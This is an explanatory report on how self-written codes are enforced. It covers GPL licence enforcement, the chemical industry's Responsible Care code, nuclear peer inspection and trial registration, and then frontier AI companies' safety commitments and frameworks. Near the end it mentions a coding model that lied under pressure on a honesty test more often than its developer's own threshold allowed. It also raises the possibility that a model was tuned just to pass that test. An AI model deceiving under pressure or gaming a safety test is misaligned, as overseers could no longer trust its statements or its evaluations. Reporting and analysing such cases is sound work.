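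If the Conservancy wins, any owner of a television that runs Linux could sue, and LG, Samsung and Roku all use Linux in their televisions. Companies that breach the licence would then be much more likely to be sued, but the penalty might be smaller. Baker Botts notes that a buyer may struggle to prove financial harm, in which case the court might only order the company to hand over the code. A company that expects nothing worse might not comply until a court orders it to.

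Vizio also has more to lose from openness than its engineers' time. In 2022 it made a gross profit of nearly $300 million from advertising and data, compared with $15 million from selling devices. The Conservancy wants software that does not track viewers. The December ruling partly protects Vizio's business because, even if Vizio has to publish the code, it does not have to let owners run a changed version on their sets.

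### How many companies still break the terms?

No reliable compliance figure covers the whole industry, partly because researchers can inspect a phone app much more easily than the software inside a washing machine. In 2011 the software company OpenLogic examined 635 popular mobile apps and found 66 that contained code under the GPL, the LGPL or the permissive Apache licence. Of these, 71 per cent failed to meet basic requirements, such as including the licence text or offering the source. OpenLogic sold compliance services and the sample was small, but such a high failure rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

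Duan, Bijlani and colleagues (2017) searched much more widely in *Identifying Open-Source License Violation and 1-day Security Risk at Large Scale*, comparing 1.6 million free Android apps with a library of open-source code. They found more than 40,000 potential violations of the GPL and a related licence, or about one for every 40 apps. Most apps contain no copyleft code, so the rate among those that do must be higher. The violations are only potential because matching code does not show whether the developer had separate permission or would have supplied the source on request.

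In its 2025 report on open-source risk, the security company Black Duck found licence conflicts in 56 per cent of the 965 commercial codebases it had audited. A conflict occurs when a component's terms clash with those of another component or with the way the company licenses its product. It becomes a breach only if the company distributes the software without resolving the conflict.

Many of Black Duck's audits take place when one company is buying another. These sales give companies a reason to comply that has little to do with Moglen or the courts. A buyer's lawyers look for copyleft code because it could oblige the new owner to publish software it has just paid for. DLA Piper, for instance, offers to check for open-source problems as part of this work. A startup that has ignored the GPL for years may have to replace the code before the sale goes through, or accept a lower price. The buyer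 can insist on compliance and, unlike an outside programmer, can inspect the private code.

None of these studies compares the same companies before and after the GPL, or before and after *Jacobsen*, so they cannot show how much compliance the licence caused. They do show that a rule with a strong sanction can still have many violators when few people look for breaches. The Conservancy depends largely on donations for this work. In the summer of 2026 it raised $250,007, partly to employ a full-time litigation lawyer. At the time, it was pursuing the 3D printer maker Bambu Lab over alleged violations of the AGPLv3, a version of the GPL that also covers software people use over a network.

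### Terms that disappear when developers reuse AI models

Licence conditions are even easier to lose in AI. Developers publish models and datasets on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, and other programmers build them into applications on GitHub, where much of the world's open-source code is stored. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences along that chain in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examining 364,000 datasets, 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects.

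When a model was built into an application, the application's permissive licence dropped the model's restrictive terms in 35.5 per cent of cases. For example, a model's licence might forbid certain uses, while an application built on it carries the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep a short notice. Someone who reads only the application's licence would not learn of the restriction, and might pass the application on to others who are also unaware of it.

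The figure is a better measure of how often licence terms are lost than of how often the law is broken. An application may download the model from its original source each time, in which case the programmer has distributed only their own code and can license it as they like. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If it does not, a model developer cannot rely on the threat of a copyright claim, which makes the GPL work, and would have to enforce its licence conditions as contract terms that users accept before downloading.

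Most of these losses look like carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype tool with rules for almost 200 licence clauses, and it could resolve 86.4 per cent of the conflicts in applications. If software can fix most of the problem, compliance must be easy, and the problem is that nobody checks. A television's owner can complain that the promised code never arrived, but nobody notices a missing use restriction because nobody is waiting for it.

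### Rewriting copyleft code with AI

Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job without being bound by the GPL. Stallman's GNU project relied on this freedom when it rewrote the tools of Unix, a proprietary operating system. Companies seldom avoided copyleft this way, because a rewrite usually cost far more than publishing some source code.

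AI coding tools have made rewriting software much less work. In March 2026 Dan Blanchard released version 7 of chardet, a Python library that identifies the likely character encoding of a text file. Mark Pilgrim had written the original and released it under the LGPL, and Blanchard had maintained it for more than a decade. Blanchard used Anthropic's Claude to rewrite the library from scratch, kept its name, and changed the licence to MIT. Companies that had been wary of the LGPL could now use chardet almost without conditions.

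Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. Programmers who want to copy a product's behaviour lawfully often use a "clean room", in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes the new version. Blanchard knew the old code well, and Claude had probably seen it in training, so neither qualified as the second team. Blanchard replied that he had started with an empty project and told Claude not to use copyleft code. In a plagiarism check, no file in the new version was more than about 1.3 per cent similar to the old one.

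The low similarity is Blanchard's best evidence, and it matters more than the lack of a clean room. The law does not require a clean room, which is a way of proving that nobody copied, and a programmer who has read the original may still write an independent version. But a court could also consider whether the new program took the original's detailed structure, which a tool that compares files may miss. Separately, the US Copyright Office holds that material generated entirely by AI has no copyright protection, so Blanchard may have had nothing to license to the extent that Claude made the creative choices.

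Even if Blanchard acted lawfully, the library's best-known version no longer carries the terms on which Pilgrim and the other contributors shared their work. They can do little about this, because copyright gives them no claim against a replacement that doesn't copy their code.

Large copyleft programs are less likely to be replaced for now. Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, told Ars Technica in May 2026 that manufacturers could not practically abandon Linux for a wholly proprietary system, because Linux and other open-source programs were too valuable and flexible. A replacement would need millions of lines of code and would have to work with thousands of different chips. Several of the other copyleft programs in Vizio's televisions, such as the tools that list files or unpack archives, are small and thoroughly documented, so a manufacturer that wanted to end its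 obligation to share their source code could start by replacing them.

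## What happened when industries and professions wrote codes for themselves?

Members of a trade association can usually break its rules and stay in business unless somebody else steps in. The association has nothing comparable to the copyright that lets a programmer enforce the GPL against a violator who needs the code. Nobody penalised American chemical companies that neglected their industry's code of conduct. Nuclear power companies, however, answered to an insurer and a federal regulator, and medical journal editors could punish researchers directly by refusing their papers.

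### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched a code called Responsible Care the next year, and members of the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified their own version in October 1989. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). Polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so careless companies hurt the reputation of careful ones. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them in industries that citizens and government thought unsafe or untrustworthy.

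Every member of the association had to adopt the code, which contained more than 100 management practices. These covered how a company organised itself, and none set a pollution target. The pollution section required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could arguably comply by using less office paper.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can punish each other.

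Supporters of the code expected embarrassment to make companies comply without penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year where well-run companies could press the laggards and share good methods. Sceptics expected heavy polluters to join to improve their reputation but do little, since membership would help them argue after an accident that they had followed accepted practice.

King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of factory emissions that begins in 1987. Their sample ran to 1996 and covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large, and members owned about a third of the plants. For each plant and year, King and Lenox calculated

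E = Σ (w × e)

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is a weight for its toxicity. They took the weights from federal rules on accidental spills, under which a company must report one pound of arsenic but can spill up to 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol before it has to report. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 2 = 12.

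They then estimated what a plant of that size in that branch of the industry would normally release in that year. They scored each plant by the gap between its actual and expected emissions, and averaged the scores across each firm's plants. They compared how fast members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences in size, public visibility and starting emissions.

Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the association, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 only non-members sped up, while members continued at their old pace.

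When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies only on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and there were few of them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that membership slowed companies' progress, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

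Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution* (2013), addressed the problem Von Stein had found in treaties, that those who sign differ from those who don't. They looked for influences on membership that had no direct link to a plant's own pollution, such as whether its owner had belonged to the association before the code existed. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equalled roughly four years of progress. The estimate is reliable only if early members were not unusually dirty for other reasons, which is open to doubt. An earlier draft put the increase at 7 to 9 per cent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

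In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. A second method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the association, gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66. Even the smaller reduction avoided $180 million in losses a year.

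The difference between accidents and emissions makes sense if members mostly followed the code where it benefited them. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours. In terms of the compliance condition, the private benefit B was large for safety advice, so companies could act on it without any threat, but it was often smaller for cutting emissions.

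When Lenox presented further results in 2002, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes the rest of the reform, which required every member to hire accredited auditors from 2005, complete its first audits by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise.

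The audits had no measurable effect on emissions or accidents. The published article of the same title (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, got the same result for accidents at 1,136 facilities. One possible reason is that the auditors checked whether a company had a management system, not how much it emitted. Another is that the code had less left to add, because by 2002 government rules already covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

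### Nuclear plants inspected by their rivals

In 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months later the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, wrote the first detailed study of INPO and judged the institute a surprising success. His title describes the companies' position after the accident. Officials told him that each utility had previously behaved like an "island unto itself", but that another meltdown anywhere could now ruin them all. The federal National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) later studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how it worked in 2010.

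About 20 people inspect a plant. A third are permanent INPO staff, a third are on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest come from other power companies for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. On site, they watch control room staff handle simulated emergencies. They avoid checklists because they want managers to think about safety rather than tick boxes. INPO sets objectives that go beyond the legal minimum. It pays salaries comparable to the industry's, so it can recruit people who understand a reactor as well as its operators do.

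INPO then grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president meets privately with the chief executives of all 26 companies and reads out every site's grade. About 40 per cent receive a 1. An executive whose plant received a 4 must explain it on the spot. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). A 5 means problems serious enough for a shutdown, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s.

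The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own jointly, covers damage at their sites and the cost of buying electricity while a reactor is out of use. NEIL staff visit INPO at least once a year to see the grades, and NEIL charges well-rated plants less. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL that it had equivalent oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. No company has ever left. Membership is legally voluntary, but running a reactor without it would be very hard.

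INPO has no legal power over a plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and can close them. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), examined how the two bodies dealt with each other. NRC inspectors stationed at each plant had to read INPO's reports, but they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them. INPO does notify the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

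INPO's pressure was not enough to fix the safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread problems, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sterner letters. More than two years later, control room operators were still falling asleep. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors because it no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run them safely (NRC, 1988).

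Accounts differ on how much INPO had to do with the order. The Deepwater Horizon commission wrote that INPO's concerns prompted it. But Murley (1988), who ran the NRC office that oversaw reactors, said in *Briefing of Maryland Congressional Delegation Regarding the Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* that the NRC's own regional office had confirmed allegations of sleeping operators that March. Both accounts could be true. Either way, INPO had known of the problem since 1984 and had not been able to make the company fix it.

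INPO had more influence once the reactors were shut, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. INPO convened a panel of industry experts that condemned the company's recovery plan, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs. Other chief executives concluded that INPO could end a career, although in this case its criticism was combined with a regulator's order.

The industry's safety record improved while INPO was inspecting plants. By 2010 plants had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns each year, and the Deepwater Horizon commission reported that collective radiation accident rates had fallen to a sixth of their 1980s level. These figures can't show how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every company with a reactor was a member, which left no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also changing its methods. It began detailed inspections of safety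 hardware in 1986, after its management reviews failed to foresee equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Companies also lose money whenever a reactor stops unexpectedly, so they had reason to prevent emergency shutdowns even without a code.

A better test would be whether plants with poor grades improved faster than others with similar problems. Outsiders cannot run it because INPO keeps the grades secret. Its officials told GAO that publicity would make companies defensive, and they would then aim for the legal minimum and speak less openly to inspectors. That is plausible, and a federal court accepted a similar argument in 1990. But secrecy has also kept safety information from the public. GAO found about a dozen cases in two years in which the NRC had issued no public notice of a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. The campaign group Public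 Citizen compared INPO's secret reports with the NRC's public ones and found problems that the NRC had apparently neither investigated nor disclosed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants* (1993).

### Editors who refused unregistered trials

A drug company that runs several trials and publishes only the favourable ones can mislead doctors without printing anything false. If researchers have to list every trial in a public registry before it starts, others can see which results went unpublished. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it. For any trial starting after 1 July 2005, researchers had to register before enrolling the first patient.

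The editors gave researchers until 13 September 2005 to register trials already under way, then softened that deadline because their wording had been unclear. ICMJE explained that journals would still accept a paper on a trial begun before July 2005 if the researchers registered the trial before submission. The rule stayed strict for newer trials, and editors can easily check compliance by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient joined.

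ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, held 13,153 trials before the rule took effect and 22,714 a month after, according to ICMJE's *Update on Trials Registration* (2007). Ganguli's *A Question of Quality* dates the two counts to 20 May and 11 October 2005. The registry opened in 2000 and grew by an average of about 50 trials a week in its first five years, then by more than 450 a week between the two counts. Much of the later increase was a backlog of older trials, but in April 2007 researchers were still registering more than 200 a week, and the total had passed 40,000.

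Other changes around that time could have raised the numbers. Until October 2004 the registry accepted only trials that federal agencies funded or that companies ran under the drug regulator's rules for experimental medicines. In January 2005 the drug industry's associations publicly encouraged their members to register. The National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs the registry, also noted a steady rise in company entries after the regulator issued guidance in 2002. These explanations fit drug companies better than universities, and Ganguli reports that universities had the sharpest surge before the deadline. The timing also suggests that the editors' deadline raised the numbers. Submissions of cancer trials rose about tenfold between April and September 2005, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases* (2005).

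Federal rules already required registration for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases before the editors demanded it. But when the drug regulator checked in mid-2004, companies had registered only 66 per cent of the trials they were supposed to, while the National Institutes of Health had registered 95 per cent of the trials it funded. The editors' rule covered far more trials and had a penalty that researchers cared about. The growth in registrations up to April 2007 came before Congress passed a broader registration statute later that year.

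When registering trials, four drug companies had been entering vague descriptions in the field for the treatment's name, though they did so less often as the deadline approached. The editors' rule could ensure that a record existed for others to check, but not that researchers registered a trial honestly.

Some researchers still register late and get published. Doctors at Alexandria University in Egypt obtained ethical approval for a surgical trial in October 2024 but sent it to the registry only in December 2025, as they acknowledge in *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*. In *A multimodal manual therapy, exercise, and psychological intervention for painful diabetic neuropathy*, the researchers report that administrative delays led them to register two weeks after their first patient had joined, when they had already enrolled four. The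 second lapse is minor, but the first defeats much of the purpose of registration, because readers have to trust that nobody changed the plan in the meantime. Two trials cannot show how common late registration is, but they do show that an editor may publish a trial despite the breach, which readers can still find by checking the registration date.

### Why did the chemical code achieve less?

The three cases differ in several ways at once, so more than one explanation could fit.

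| Possible explanation | Chemical companies | Nuclear companies | Medical researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | About 180 members | 26 companies in 2010 | Very large group |
| One member's failure hurts the rest | Yes | Yes | Only slightly |
| Low cost of compliance | No, for emissions | No | Yes |
| Breaches easy to detect | No, because the code set no targets | Yes, for inspectors | Yes, for anyone |
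| Regulator behind the code | No | Yes | Only for some trials |
| Someone withholds something after a breach | No | Insurer and regulator | Editors |

Having few members helped INPO. A poor grade is more embarrassing when it is one of a few dozen and every rival chief executive is in the room. The joint bodies of AI companies could also have this advantage. But thousands of researchers who had never met followed the editors' rule, which was backed by a sanction. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups need sanctions more than small ones do.

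A more serious rival explanation is that the editors succeeded because they asked for something easy. Registering a trial means filling in a form, which takes little effort compared with rebuilding a chemical plant. Ease cannot be the whole reason, because companies had left a third of their eligible trials unregistered when only the federal rules applied. Still, the editors' success is weak evidence that the same threat would make anyone accept a large expense.

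Chemical emissions were unusually easy to measure, and King and Lenox pointed out that their research would have been almost impossible in many other industries. But nobody could use the federal database to prove that a company had broken Responsible Care, because the code never specified how much a company had to cut. The editors' rule was precise, so checking a date was enough to tell whether it had been followed. INPO's objectives were broad, but expert inspectors decided whether a plant met them, much as courts decide what violates the Sherman Act's vague ban. The chemical industry's certified auditors did not make that kind of judgment about the code, because they were checking the management system.

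Shared blame is a better explanation of why companies write codes than of why they obey them. The chemical and nuclear industries both feared that one company's disaster would damage the rest. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, observes that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, which studies the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, suggests that most firms may be willing to comply only if the few that would otherwise take advantage are coerced, much as Ostrom found among irrigators.

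A trade association is also poorly placed to force its members to comply. The Chemical Manufacturers Association was founded to protect its members from harmful regulation, and it still lobbied for them. The Deepwater Horizon commission saw the same conflict in the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the oil industry's drilling standards while opposing stricter rules. One industry representative told the commission that those standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". INPO was a separate organisation with its own inspectors, although nuclear power companies paid for it and their executives sat on its board.

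INPO had a regulator behind it, the NRC, but not an especially reliable one. In 1987 GAO counted only five operating plants that the NRC had shut in 25 years, and criticised it for leaving others open with similar problems. But closure was enormously expensive, and the Peach Bottom shutdown made the threat easier to believe. The Environmental Protection Agency regulated the chemical industry but did not enforce Responsible Care. A code can also have force without a regulator inspecting anyone. Medical editors showed this, as did American research funders in the 1970s, when they attached recombinant DNA safety rules to their grants.

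Political opposition blocked federal and state rules on how coal-burning electric utilities store toxic ash. The utilities that had opposed the rules relied instead on a voluntary plan written by their own industry group, and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in eastern Tennessee gave way, and more than a billion gallons spilled across the surrounding county and into its rivers.

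## What have frontier AI developers promised, and have they kept it?

Frontier AI developers wrote most of their own safety rules. They made joint promises to the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and most of the leading companies have also published their own safety frameworks. No insurer or regulator was checking compliance when they made these promises, so much of the evidence about whether they kept them comes from what the companies chose to publish.

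### From the White House to Seoul

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to red-team new models, which means having people inside and outside the firm attack them to find dangerous behaviour, and to work towards sharing information about risks. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. The last two commitments covered research into social harms and the use of AI against problems such as cancer.

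The companies meant to keep these promises until regulations on much the same issues came into force. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it did not apply to weaker new models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the version for the September signatories instead covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

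On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had signed a second set of promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would define thresholds at which the risks from a model became intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. In the strongest promise, in paragraph IV, companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risks below their thresholds.

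The Seoul signatories also left themselves a way out by agreeing that their approaches "may evolve", as long as they published the changes and their reasons.

Anthropic had already published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous ability, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model has it. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "High" for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At a higher level, "Critical", it requires safeguards during development.

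METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had counted 12 frameworks by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. Ten months after the deadline, six of the 16 original Seoul signatories were not on METR's list: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. They appear not to have kept the Seoul promise that is easiest to check, though some could argue that they build no frontier models, the only models the commitments cover, and METR may not count every document that a company would call a framework.

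### How strong are the promises on paper?

Readers can grade the sample clauses below on obligation, precision and delegation, the three features that Abbott and colleagues use. The xAI clause comes from *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, which tracks how AI companies change and break their safety policies.

| Clause | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
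|---|---|---|---|
| White House: publish a report on every significant new public model within scope | Low: voluntary | Medium: lists what the report must cover, but sets no date | None |
| Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Low: voluntary, though firmly worded | Low: each company sets its own thresholds | Very low: outside input "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI's framework: do not release a "High" model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Low: voluntary when written | Medium: defines "High" but not "sufficiently" | Very low: an internal group reviews the risks |
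| xAI's framework: do not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a named test | Low: voluntary when written | High: names the test and the number | None |

Obligation is low throughout because, when companies made these promises, nobody could sue them for breaking one, although California has since required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Precision varies much more. But without an outside judge, a company can still decide that a precise rule does not apply, as xAI did within a week of publishing its own.

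In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so a lack of knowledge does not explain most of the gap between the median and that figure.

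The weakest parts were those that would let an outsider hold a company to its commitments. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could make or veto them. Several measured their risk against their competitors' risk, which would let the whole industry lower its standards together.

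These scores measure what companies wrote, not how they behave, so a company with a thin framework could still run a careful laboratory, or the reverse. The scorers gave credit for the presence of a commitment without judging its quality, and they took their ideal from earlier work by Campos, a co-author of the study, and others. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. The results are better evidence that the frameworks are hard to enforce than that the companies are careless.

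### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues assessed companies' conduct using the companies' own public documents. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company earned a point only if its documents contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and counted only evidence they had gathered by 31 December 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they judged the company's flagship.

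Two members of the team separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The disagreements came largely from the wording of the commitments, since it is hard to decide, for instance, what would count as "advancing privacy".

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). Nine other companies scored between 37 and 53 per cent, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.

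The 16 companies averaged 17 per cent for protecting model weights. Eleven scored zero on all three indicators, which covered cybersecurity, limits on which staff can reach the weights, and a programme to detect insider threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Google and Amazon met one each. Only Anthropic had publicly indicated that it had an insider threat programme. Companies also scored poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 per cent, although such rewards are of little use unless people know about them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing private information with the government, through testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

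A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company may have a good insider-threat programme and not describe it, because the details could help a thief. Some companies on the list mostly build products on other firms' models and have few weights of their own to protect, so the promise on weight security may hardly apply to them.

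The scoring could also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically earned points for marking AI-generated content, which helped raise the average on that commitment to 92 per cent. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers had to take the companies' own documents at face value.

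The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, although both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. That would be the screening effect Von Stein found in treaties. Testing for it would require scores for the same companies from before July 2023, which nobody has produced.

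A year after the first signing, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven companies about their progress, and all but Inflection replied. She found more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and reporting to the public. Wang and colleagues later found roughly the same from documents, but both sets of evidence came from the companies.

Wang and colleagues propose a milder version of NAGPRA's inventories for AI. Six months after making a commitment, each company would report what it had done to meet it.

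### Grades from a campaigning institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more recent conduct. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, organised it under 37 indicators in six areas, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades and did not publish the individual ones.

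| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. They also faulted OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisory group.

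The institute exists partly to campaign on this issue. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. One of the institute's indicators records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a policy that a careful company could reasonably disagree with. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey.

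The grades therefore reflect both the companies' conduct and their agreement with the panel on policy, and a panel with other views would probably have graded more generously. The ranking of the companies is more trustworthy than the letter grades, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also scored highly in Wang and colleagues' study, which used a different method. The index is weaker confirmation of SaferAI's results, because its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although the institute's own reviewers did the grading.

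Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose models anyone can download and run. Its customers decide how to adapt a model and can add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that open models allow independent scrutiny.

Some indicators, such as whether a company stops users from training away a model's safeguards, are much harder to meet once the weights are public. But open weights do not explain why Mistral lacks the full safety framework it promised at Seoul, since Meta published one while it was known for open-weight models. A developer that cannot recall a model after release arguably has more reason to test it beforehand and publish the results.

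### Broken rules and narrow readings

A company can fail to keep a safety promise by breaking the rule, by reading it so narrowly that it no longer applies, or by rewriting it. Fines would deter breaches, but preventing narrow readings requires an outside judge, and neither helps if the company can rewrite the rule before it becomes burdensome.

xAI's late framework is a plain breach. In February 2025, the month of the Seoul deadline, it published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that a fuller version came out in August, six months late, and gives no explanation from the company. xAI could say that a draft met the deadline, but a document without real content does not do what the signatories promised.

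Anthropic has reported smaller breaches of its own. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that neither lapse had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the interval between tests to six months so that staff would not rush them. The lapses were minor, and outsiders would not have known about the three-day delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it, so a company that reports its own breaches can look worse than one that never checks for them.

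The dispute over xAI's honesty rule is more serious. The August framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts what it appears to believe under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on a computer than when it only chats.

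Her argument is stronger. A limit on how often "a model" may lie has no obvious exception for coding models, and a company that wanted one could have written it in beforehand. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49 per cent, within the limit. That may reflect real improvement, but xAI may also have trained or tuned the model until it just passed, which a precise threshold makes easy.

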